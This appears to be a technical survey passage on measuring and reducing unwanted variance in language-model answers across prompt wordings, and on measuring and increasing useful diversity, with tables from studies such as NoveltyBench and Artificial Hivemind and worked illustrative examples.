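Repeating one prompt may make a model seem more certain than it is if its confidence depends on that wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of answers is more informative when spread over several paraphrases. They used the first 1,000 validation questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (questions typed into a search engine), and ran each experiment five times.

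They also proposed an alternative to semantic entropy, which treats two answers as either the same or different. Their measure turns each answer into a vector and adds up the variance along every dimension. Like the variance of scores, this total splits into variance within wordings and variance between them.

Suppose "Canberra" is the vector (1, 0), "Sydney" is (0, 1), and a model answers each of two wordings of a question twice. If it answers Canberra both times for one wording and Sydney both times for the other, the total variance is 0.5, all of it between wordings. If it gives each answer once per wording, the total is still 0.5, but all of it is within wordings. The experiments used more complicated vectors that reflected partial similarities between answers.

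The table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5:

| Questions and measure | 6 answers, one wording | 6 answers, six wordings | 12 answers, one wording | 12 answers, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.756 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.831 |
| TriviaQA, total variance | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.874 |
| Natural Questions, semantic entropy | 0.602 | 0.620 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Natural Questions, total variance | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.711 |

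In every row, six answers to six wordings were at least as informative as twelve answers to one wording. Paraphrasing also didn't lower accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved AUROC but produced more wrong answers.

The benefit varied between models. With 12 answers, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC by 4 to 5 points for the chat version of Llama 2 7B but by less than 1 point for the base version. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model for chat makes it more sensitive to wording. As evidence, they report that differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the variance for the chat model and 34% for the base model on TriviaQA with two wordings.

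That share is weak evidence because its formula gives 50% for a question whose answers never vary. The formula adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the shares were averaged over questions, a model that often repeats itself exactly would look more sensitive to wording than it is.

### Adding a sentence instead of rewording

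Wu and colleagues leave the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence in front of it. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they remark that an artist might release one in any year. The sentence should fit the topic without giving information about the answer. They compare 30 answers to the original prompt with 30 answers to prompts that have an added sentence:

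C3 = 1 − D(original answers, answers with an added sentence)

C3 stands for Cross-Contextual Consistency, and D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. These are the average AUROC values for 16 models:

| Benchmark | Identical prompt repeated | Paraphrases | Added sentence (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
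| MMLU statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

C3 scored highest on all six benchmarks, beating repetition of the prompt by 0.015 to 0.079, but it was not much better than guessing on MMLU statistics. Adding a sentence to the prompt can't expose an error that the model repeats in every context, and Wu and colleagues found a cluster of MMLU statistics questions with stable answers and low accuracy. They attribute this cluster to misconceptions that models share.

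The score also doesn't measure a model's uncertainty. If a model names Canberra half the time and Sydney half the time, and adding a sentence to the prompt leaves this split unchanged, the distance is 0 and C3 is perfect. A tester should therefore also report how often repeated answers to the original prompt agree.

To check that the sentences were neutral, the number of correct answers on MMLU statistics was compared with and without them. The differences centred on zero for all 26 models in this test. The sentences therefore had no general tendency to help or mislead, but individual sentences could still do either if their effects cancel out.

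Paraphrasing did worse than repeating the prompt on every benchmark, the opposite of what Cox and colleagues found. Wu's team attributes this to paraphrases that change the question's meaning, which would make well-founded answers look unstable. That is plausible, and the two studies also used different models and scoring methods. But in Wu's figures, paraphrasing is worse than repetition by exactly 0.034 on all four reported measures for HumanEval, and by exactly 0.020 on three of them for SVAMP. Different measures rarely change by identical amounts, so someone should recalculate these baselines before concluding that paraphrasing doesn't help. A fair test would use the same models, carefully checked paraphrases and the same number of answers for each method.

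### Supported claims and true claims

When an answer should rest on a supplied document, a tester can split the answer into separate claims and check whether the document states or entails each one. The support rate is the share of claims that the document supports. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, similarly splits long answers into small factual claims and checks each against an external source.

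Support and truth can come apart. Suppose an article mistakenly says that Australia's parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1928, and a model uses it to write an answer with four claims:

| Claim | In the article? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament previously sat in Melbourne. | Yes | Yes |
| It moved to Canberra in 1928. | Yes | No |
| The Duke of York opened the new building. | No | Yes |
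| Parliament sat in Sydney before Melbourne. | No | No |

The support rate and the share of true claims are both 50%, but different claims count toward each. A tester checking whether the summary is faithful to its source should reject the claim about the Duke of York, and a tester checking historical accuracy should reject the year 1928.

Agreement across wordings doesn't guarantee that the source article supports the answer, because a model can ignore the article and repeat something from memory every time. If different wordings lead the system to different documents, two answers can contradict each other even though each is fully supported by its own document.

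### Which part of a retrieval system causes the variation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component called the retriever selects documents, and a language model called the generator writes an answer from them. Rewording a question can affect both. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, separates the two effects with three measurements:

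- Document overlap is the number of documents that two wordings both retrieve, divided by the number that either retrieves. If each retrieves five and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%.
- End-to-end agreement compares the answers when each wording retrieves its own documents.
- Generator agreement compares the answers when every wording receives the documents retrieved for the original question.

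The researchers used five paraphrases per question, five Wikipedia passages per search and deterministic decoding. An LLM judge decided whether two answers agreed. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B before any extra training. Accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer or, for ELI5 and Natural Questions, that a judge considered correct.

| Question set | Document overlap | Agreement: own → same documents | Accuracy: own → same documents |
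|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 → 88.5 | 73.3 → 75.0 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 → 71.9 | 42.4 → 39.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 → 76.4 | 32.7 → 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 → 69.7 | 11.0 → 15.0 |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | 27.1 | 62.8 → 74.2 | 71.3 → 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 → 68.2 | 58.8 → 57.9 |

Holding the retrieved documents constant removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, so the retriever and the generator both contribute to it. The effect was largest when the wordings had retrieved different documents. On Natural Questions, this raised agreement by 25.5 points when document overlap was below 20%, and by 4.3 points when it was above 50%.

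Accuracy hardly changed, and it fell slightly on three of the six sets. Giving every wording of the prompt the same documents also gives every answer the same gaps and mistakes.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how the judge scores long answers, not from the generator. The judge is instructed to count two such answers as inconsistent if they provide different information, even if both are true and supported by the documents. The study measures agreement and correctness, but it doesn't check claims against the retrieved documents.

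The paraphrases had to be written carefully to preserve the meaning of the questions. On HotpotQA, the system gave exactly the reference answer to 37.0% of the original questions. For the paraphrases, the figure was 36.4% when the paraphrasing model had seen the correct answer and 27.4% when it hadn't. In one case, a paraphrase changed a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background.

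### Rewarding answers that agree

The researchers then trained the generator to agree with itself. During training, it writes four answers to each of six paraphrases, 24 in total. The reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases:

rᵢⱼ = [1/((n−1)g)] Σᵤ≠ᵢ Σₘ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ)

Here n is the number of paraphrases, g is the number of answers to each, and o is an answer. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for answers to the same paraphrase. To save computation, the researchers compare each answer with three randomly chosen answers instead of all 20.

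If 15 of the other 20 answers are "Canberra" and five are "Sydney", "Canberra" earns a reward of 0.75 and "Sydney" earns 0.25. If the numbers are reversed, so are the rewards, because the formula gives the higher reward to whichever answer is more common.

The researchers measure similarity with BLEU, a word-overlap score that suits one-word answers better than long ones. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore on Natural Questions left accuracy and judged agreement about the same but increased GPU power use by 37%.

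For the four sets with short answers, the researchers added a second reward for matching the answer key. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, they rewarded agreement alone, with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| Question set | Answer key used? | Accuracy: before → after | End-to-end agreement: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
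| TriviaQA | Yes | 74 → 83 | 77.8 → 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 42 → 48 | 62.5 → 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 37 → 40 | 65.5 → 77.8 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 12 → 25 | 48.2 → 72.3 |
| ELI5 | No | 74 → 78 | 62.8 → 72.7 |
| Natural Questions | No | 61 → 59 | 53.2 → 59.3 |

Agreement rose on all six sets and accuracy rose on five, but agreement on wrong answers probably rose too. On MuSiQue after training, 72.3% of pairs agreed while only about 25% of answers were right, so at least 47% of pairs must have agreed on an answer scored as wrong. Before training, that share was between 36% and 48%. This calculation assumes that accuracy is about the same for paraphrases as for the original questions.

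The changes on ELI5 and Natural Questions are small, and the study gives no confidence intervals. Most of its accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per set. If so, the gain on ELI5 is four questions and the loss on Natural Questions is two.

### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

The case for rewarding agreement is that people can often tell that two questions are equivalent even when they don't know the answer. Caspar Oesterheld, in a post shared on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of whether insects are conscious. Nobody has a verified answer, but a model should respond similarly to equivalent versions of the question, and software can easily check this on a large scale.

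Agreement could also improve accuracy, because a model that invents an answer is less likely to invent the same one under every wording. On Natural Questions, rewarding agreement led to a judged accuracy of 59%, compared with 52% for rewarding word overlap with a reference answer. However, word overlap is a poor way to grade long answers, so this comparison doesn't show that agreement is better than a good answer key.

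Two other results from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* look stronger than they are. Training Qwen2.5 3B on TriviaQA by rewarding only agreement raised the share of replies that exactly matched the reference answer from 42.0% to 51.5%. But the share that contained the reference answer anywhere rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%, so the model mostly learned to leave out extra words. On ELI5, the same model's judged accuracy rose from 38% to 58% after training. Increasing the temperature from 0 to 0.5 without any training brought it to 52%, so most of that gain may not require training.

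Oesterheld tested directly whether more consistent models are also more competent. The models rated critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, and he compared their ratings of each critique with those of a slightly reworded version. He used 398 rewrites, all approved by hand, and 20 to 40 ratings of each version. He divided the differences by the overall variance of the model's ratings, so that a model couldn't look consistent by giving everything the same score. A separate error score measured how well the model ranked the critiques.

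Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors was 0.38, or 0.19 with one extreme model included. Across 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature, it was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano. For Claude Haiku 3, it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Even for GPT-5 Nano, inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variance in ranking errors, so choosing the most consistent prompt would be an unreliable way to find the one with the fewest errors. Oesterheld describes the experiment as preliminary, and it involved no training.

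Agreement between answers is a weak sign of accuracy, and training a model to agree with itself can also make that sign weaker. Suppose a model gives mixed answers to 20 questions. For 12 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. For the other eight, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 30% of the time. The model's average accuracy is (12 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.3)/20 = 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% and agreement becomes perfect. But the model now gives the same wrong answer every time to eight questions that used to produce conflicting answers, so nobody can find those errors by comparing answers.

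The researchers who trained the retrieval system acknowledge that their method can produce consistent errors, but argue that these are better than inconsistent ones because they make the system more predictable. Nalbandyan and colleagues take a similar view. This argument suits developers who have an answer key more than users who don't.

Accuracy collapsed when Elazar's team trained BERT for agreement alone. The penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to prevent this, but it can also preserve the original model's errors. Before using agreement as a reward, a developer should therefore label a few hundred questions and keep them out of training. The developer can then take the questions that the model first answered correctly under only some wordings, and count how many it now always gets right and how many it now gives the same wrong answer to every time. These counts show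 whether the model is learning the facts or only becoming more consistent.

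## Measuring and increasing useful variety

A question about Australia's capital should get the same answer under every wording, but a model that repeats itself is little help to someone looking for ideas. Suppose a person asks five times for a good Mother's Day gift and gets these replies:

1. Give her flowers.
2. A bouquet would be lovely.
3. Buy some fresh blooms.
4. Cook her dinner.
5. Give her earrings.

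The first three replies suggest the same gift, so a measure of useful variety should count them as one idea, for a total of three across all the replies. It should also rate flowers and earrings as more different than flowers and a bouquet.

### Five answers with three ideas

The table applies four measures to two pairs of these replies. The embedding distances are invented but plausible.

| Measure | Calculation for two answers | Same gift (1 and 2) | Different gifts (1 and 5) |
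|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 1 − shared words / all the different words used | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Compression diversity | compressed size / original size of the joined texts | Higher | Lower |
| Embedding diversity | 1 − cosine similarity | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Functional diversity | a judge decides whether they differ in a way that matters | Same | Different |

Vocabulary diversity ranks the pairs in the wrong order, because replies 1 and 5 share "give" and "her" while replies 1 and 2 share no words. It averages 0.91 over all ten pairs, close to the maximum of 1. Compression has the same problem. A program such as gzip stores repeated text only once, so it detects the repeated "Give her" but not the repeated gift. It also adds about 18 bytes to every file, which distorts the score for short answers.

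Embedding diversity, the average distance between pairs of answers, ranks sets of gift suggestions correctly in this example. When three of the five suggestions are flowers, three pairs match and seven don't. If each flower pair has a distance of 0.1 and each of the other pairs 0.3, the average is 0.24. Five different gifts would score 0.30, and one gift in five wordings would score 0.10. But the scale depends on the embedding model, and you can't tell from 0.24 that there are three ideas.

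Counting distinct meanings gives the answer directly, but it treats a rare idea the same as a common one. If 98 of 100 replies suggest flowers, one suggests dinner and one suggests earrings, the count is still three. The effective number of ideas corrects for this:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of replies with each idea. It is 2.6 for the five replies above and 1.1 for the hundred.

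The number of distinct answers also depends on how the scorer groups them, as it does for factual answers. Jain and colleagues link every pair of answers that a judge considers equivalent, then count the linked groups, so a single reply that suggests both flowers and dinner can merge the flowers group with the dinner group. Zhang and colleagues compare each new answer with one random member of each existing group and put it in the first group that matches, so their count can depend on the order of the answers.

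### What people see as different

Jain and colleagues give the judge in the last row of the table a definition of which differences matter for the task's category. They tested this approach on 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers from seven of their eight task categories, leaving out maths because the annotators weren't confident enough in the subject.

Of the 22 annotators, 11 marked each pair "same" or "different" according to whether a user would see a meaningful difference. The other 11 also saw the definition for the task. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, which suggests that the definitions match what people already notice. This table shows how well each measure correlated with the first group's majority verdict:

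| Measure | All 105 pairs | Creative writing | Advice or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o with the task definition | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the task definition | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with the task definition | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

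The judges did best overall, but the comparison favors them over embeddings. People and judges both gave yes-or-no verdicts, so a judge can reach a correlation of 1. Embedding distances are graded scores, and if half the pairs are "different" and no two distances are equal, their correlation can reach only about 0.87, even when every "different" pair ranks above every "same" pair. Embeddings may therefore separate the pairs nearly as well as the judges.

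The sample is also small, with 15 pairs per category from only five prompts. A judge that got all 15 right could still have an error rate of up to 18%. In creative writing, where variety matters most, two of the three judges did worse than embeddings. The judges also received the correct task category, which a model working alone would sometimes get wrong.

Despite these limits, the results support using a task-guided judge for questions with a definite answer, where measures based on vocabulary and embeddings did much worse. For stories and poems, it is safer to have people label some pairs of outputs before choosing a measure.

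### Ten answers, two or three ideas

Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench, a benchmark of 1,100 requests, such as "Tell me a riddle", that have many good answers. They sampled ten answers to each request from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1, then used a classifier trained on human labels to count the distinct answers.

They also estimated how much a user would gain from reading the answers in order:

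utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, and p is the chance that the user asks for another one, set to 0.8. The quality uᵢ is a score from 1 to 10 from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. nᵢ is 1 if answer i is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one.

If all five Mother's Day replies have a quality of 8, their utility is 4.6. Moving dinner and earrings to second and third place raises the utility to 5.8, because fewer users stop before they see a new idea. Five different gifts would have a utility of 8.

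| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest Gemma and Llama models gave more distinct answers than the largest, but GPT-4o gave slightly more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Counting distinct answers alone can be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most of all 20 models but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, so many of its extra answers were evidently poor.

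The classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of test pairs. If it wrongly separated a fifth of matching pairs, it would count about two meanings in ten answers that all mean the same thing. The lowest scores in the table may therefore reflect almost complete repetition.

Eight of the researchers wrote answers to 100 of the requests. Their answers were more diverse than those of most models, even though all eight work or study at the same university. Such human baselines are rare, but researchers who knew the purpose of the exercise may not write like ordinary users.

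### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models often fails to produce variety, because models repeat one another's ideas as well as their own. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per model to each request.

When a model answered the same request more than once, the average embedding similarity between its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main groups in a two-dimensional plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

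Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these figures prove. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

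It is therefore wrong to describe the answers as two groups, but correcting this hardly makes the models look more varied. Some of the rarer comparisons came from replies that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 newer answers that settled on one, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the results for time overstate the lack of variety in metaphors generally.

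Their more important objection concerns the similarity threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compare it with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that express different ideas in reply to the same request:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
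|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to an LLM | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different groups according to embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity of 0.8 can therefore mean that one answer compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Some excess similarity remains, since Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity, two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough because the chart behind the 61.2% seems to count requests by their average similarity rather than individual pairs.

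The missing evidence is a large set of human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might choose that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

Low variety still seems to be a problem in newer models. Across the 15 models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805.

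### Variety before and after alignment

Some of the loss of variety appears to come from alignment, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests, with ten answers to each request.

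| Version | Distinct answers out of 10 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Aligned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the aligned model, but the aligned model's quality score was 5.95 times as high. The diversity ratio compares counts, whereas the quality ratio depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting one point from both quality scores would raise their ratio to about 24. The base model's quality score of 1.28 also suggests that many of its eight distinct answers were useless to the person asking.

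This comparison covers a single model family. Jain and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which functional diversity did not necessarily collapse during alignment, although earlier research had found that token probabilities become more concentrated.

### Asking for the right kind of difference

The cheapest remedy is to ask for variety in the prompt. Earlier methods ask for "different" answers without specifying what should differ. Jain and colleagues' task-dependent sampling adds that information:

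1. The model sorts the request into one of the eight task categories.
2. A program adds an instruction for that category. For a maths problem, it asks for different methods and states that only one answer is correct. For a question with one correct answer, it says that the answer should stay the same.
3. The model writes five answers in a single reply, or writes them one at a time with the earlier answers still in view.

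A test of five models on 344 prompts compared task-dependent sampling with high temperatures and general requests for variety. On questions with one correct answer, high temperatures and general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, while task-dependent sampling kept the three commercial models to one. On maths problems, task-dependent sampling produced two or three methods, but a general request for different answers in one reply did not produce varied methods. Task-dependent sampling also increased variety in stories, advice and other open-ended tasks for all five models. It made no significant difference when a request had several definite answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country, presumably because it is already clear what counts as a different answer.

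On MATH-500, writing all the solutions in one reply gave the best accuracy for every model except Mistral 7B. On SimpleQA, the best method varied by model, but accuracy was often about the same as with ordinary sampling and sometimes higher.

The model gave the same answer each time it was asked a factual question, but this is weak evidence of reliability because it could see its earlier answers and was instructed not to change them.

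The sampling instruction tells the model to vary tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure, and the judge counts answers as different if they differ in those same elements. The gain in creative writing therefore shows that the models followed the instruction, but readers may not find the results as varied as the judge did.

### Rewording the request and asking for probabilities

Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler changes to the request for a metaphor. In one version, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach. These changes add a demand for originality, so they aren't paraphrases.

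The gain depended heavily on the measure. With the poet prompt, one embedding-based estimate of how many independent directions the answers spread over rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts.

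However, the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may contain original ideas, or they may be too obscure to express any clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test quality, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Verbalized sampling asks the model to state a range of answers and how likely each one is:

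1. Ask for several answers, each with a probability. For the gift question, the model might write flowers 50%, dinner 30% and earrings 20%.
2. Draw one answer at random according to those probabilities.

A model that nearly always says "flowers" when asked for one gift would then suggest something else half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues cite *Verbalized Sampling* (2026) among earlier work showing that prompts can raise measured diversity. The percentages the model states are generated text and may not match how often it would give each answer. A tester can compare them with the answers to repeated ordinary requests.

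The random draw is risky for factual questions. If the model assigns 90% to Canberra and 10% to Sydney as Australia's capital, drawing by those probabilities gives the wrong answer one time in ten, while always taking the most likely answer avoids the error. Verbalized sampling therefore requires first deciding whether the request has more than one good answer, as Jain's method does.

### Switching between two models

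Wang and colleagues' method, called BACo, uses both versions of a model to write a single answer. One form of it works like this:

1. Both models calculate probabilities for the next token.
2. If the aligned model's likeliest token is a function word, such as "and" or "if", the aligned model writes it.
3. Otherwise, the program looks at the base model's likeliest token. If its probability is below a threshold, the base model writes the next word. If not, the aligned model does.
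4. The process repeats, and the program switches models only between words.

Suppose the answer so far is "This summer you could visit" and the threshold is 0.4. If the base model's most likely destination has a probability of 0.15, many continuations are plausible, so the base model generates the destination. If the next word is almost certain, the aligned model generates it. Raising the threshold increases diversity because the base model generates more of the words, while lowering it favours quality.

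Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instructions, dialogue and stories with 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They report that its best version improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest methods that need no extra training, and say that human evaluations support the result. Because the figure combines the two, it doesn't mean that users got 21.3% more ideas. The method also has to run both models, and commercial services often don't offer access to the base model.

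### Merging the two models

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, build one model from the layers of both versions. If each version has L layers, the steps are:

1. Choose a split position i between 1 and L − 1.
2. Copy layers 1 to i from the aligned model.
3. Copy layers i + 1 to L from the base model and stack them on top.

The merged model needs no further training and is no larger than the originals. With a smaller i, more layers come from the base model. The order is based on the hypothesis that early layers have more influence on variety of wording and later layers on variety of content.

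Sumita and colleagues tried every split for Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 7 billion parameters, and generated ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in four tasks. Embedding diversity was higher than in the aligned model at almost every split. When they reversed the order of the layers, the wording usually varied less, which is largely consistent with their hypothesis.

Quality was measured only for translation and summarization, because stories and dialogue have too many good answers to compare with one reference text. People need variety least in translation and summarization, and the effect on the quality of stories is still unknown.

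Merging and changing the temperature can be compared by plotting diversity against quality and measuring the area each method covers. A larger area means better combinations of diversity and quality. For Llama 2 summaries, with diversity measured using embeddings, merging scored 10.3 and changing the aligned model's temperature scored 3.3. For Qwen, merging was no better on this measure than changing the base model's temperature.

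Two features of the test favour merging. The test used 31 merging settings for Llama 2 and 27 for Qwen but only 11 temperature settings, and extra settings can only enlarge the area covered. The aligned models received plain text without the chat format they were trained on, which probably explains why the aligned version of Qwen did worse than its base model. Sumita and colleagues warn that a merged model may lose some of the safety behaviour learned during alignment, so it needs separate safety tests before anyone uses it.

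### Does variety have to cost quality?

Researchers often describe a trade-off between diversity and quality, and several of these results seem to confirm it. In Sumita's tests, raising the temperature generally increased diversity, while quality stayed fairly steady up to a temperature of 1 and then fell sharply. After alignment, Llama 3's output was better but less varied.

Jain and colleagues argue that poor measures create part of this trade-off. When they scored GPT-4o's answers by vocabulary diversity and a general reward model, methods that increased diversity clearly lowered quality. With task-guided judges for diversity and a grading checklist for each prompt to measure quality, the loss was negligible. The loss was more noticeable for the two open-weight models, which assigned only about half the prompts to the right task category.

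A general reward model could penalize a good but unusual answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models and LLM judges correlated less strongly with people's average ratings when answers were similar in quality. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when scores are close together. Even so, small differences in reward are a poor reason to reject a varied set of answers.

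However, the checklists could miss a real loss of quality. One checklist, for a four-line love poem, requires only that the answer be a poem, be about love and have exactly four lines, so a dull poem passes as easily as a good one. With criteria this loose, many answers will score near the top of the 1-to-5 scale whichever method produced them. A stronger test would have people rate the answers without knowing the method.

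Researchers also disagree about who should fix the problem. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* found that one sampling method failed to restore variety and concluded from this that models need different training. They object that one method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and that the paper didn't show that any change in training would help. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and treats training as one part of the solution, alongside changes in how people sample from a model.

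The evidence so far supports a limited version of Jain's argument. Some methods produce more variety than raising the temperature does for the same loss of quality, so the trade-off seen with temperature isn't fixed. But changing BACo's threshold to get more variety still lowers quality, and nobody has shown that variety can be increased without losing quality in tasks such as fiction, where quality is hardest to measure.

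The more answers a user will read, the more quality is worth giving up for variety. Suppose one model gives the same answer ten times with a quality of 9, and another gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 6. The first is better for someone who reads only one answer. But NoveltyBench's formula accounts for the probability p that the user asks for another answer. With p = 0.8, the first model has a utility of about 2 and the second has a utility of 6. The second model has the higher utility whenever p is above about one in three.

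## Reducing unwanted variance and measuring the reduction

A developer who reports that a method "halves variance" has left out most of what a reader needs to know. Here is a made-up result in which the claim is true and rewording matters as much as before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to two wordings of a question disagree | 30% | 15% |
| Answers to one wording, asked twice, disagree | 20% | 5% |
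| Difference, which is due to wording | 10 points | 10 points |

The method removed run-to-run noise but did not change the effect of wording. Disagreement between wordings fell from 30% to 15%, an absolute reduction of 15 percentage points and a relative reduction of 50%. Agreement therefore rose from 70% to 85%, a relative gain of only 21%. A fall in disagreement from 2% to 1% would also be a 50% reduction, although it would affect only one pair of answers in a hundred. It is therefore best to report the rates before and after and let readers work out the change.

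A complete claim covers five things:

- which variance fell, with a separate figure for repeats of the identical prompt
- how many wordings and runs each question had, who or what wrote the wordings, and the temperature
- the baseline, tested with the same number of wordings and runs (the ERGO comparison used three runs with resets and ten without)
- whether the test used new questions, and wordings that played no part in training
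- the uncertainty of the reduction

To put a confidence interval on a reduction in disagreement, a tester can calculate the change for each question and find the standard error of the mean change. If the mean reduction is 15 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 40 points over 400 questions, the standard error is 40/√400 = 2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 19 points.

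### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature makes repeats of one prompt agree more often, but it can't make two wordings favour the same answer. Suppose a model chooses between Canberra and Sydney. The table shows how often two wordings produce different answers:

| Chance of "Canberra" under each wording, at temperature 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 42% | 31% | 0% |
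| 70% and 40% | 54% | 63% | 100% |

In the top row, the model's most likely answer is Canberra under both wordings, so lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more often. In the bottom row, the most likely answer under the second wording is Sydney, so lowering the temperature makes them agree less often. Average agreement over many questions can therefore improve while agreement on questions like the one in the bottom row gets worse.

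de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, compared answers to everyday requests with answers to a rewording of each. Similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, rose as the temperature fell and was highest at 0. That suggests the top row is the more common case. The measure combines noise with the effect of wording, though, so the rise doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to wording.

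### Voting over wordings

A system can also generate several wordings of a question, answer each one and return the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each wording independently has the same chance of producing the right one. Two users ask the question, and the system takes a separate vote over five wordings for each user.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a vote of five is right | Users disagree: single answers | Users disagree: votes |
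|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 48% | 43% |

Voting works well when the model is usually right, but it helps little on close questions, where answers vary most. When the model is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often. In practice, answers to similar wordings also share errors, so voting over five of them helps less than the table suggests.

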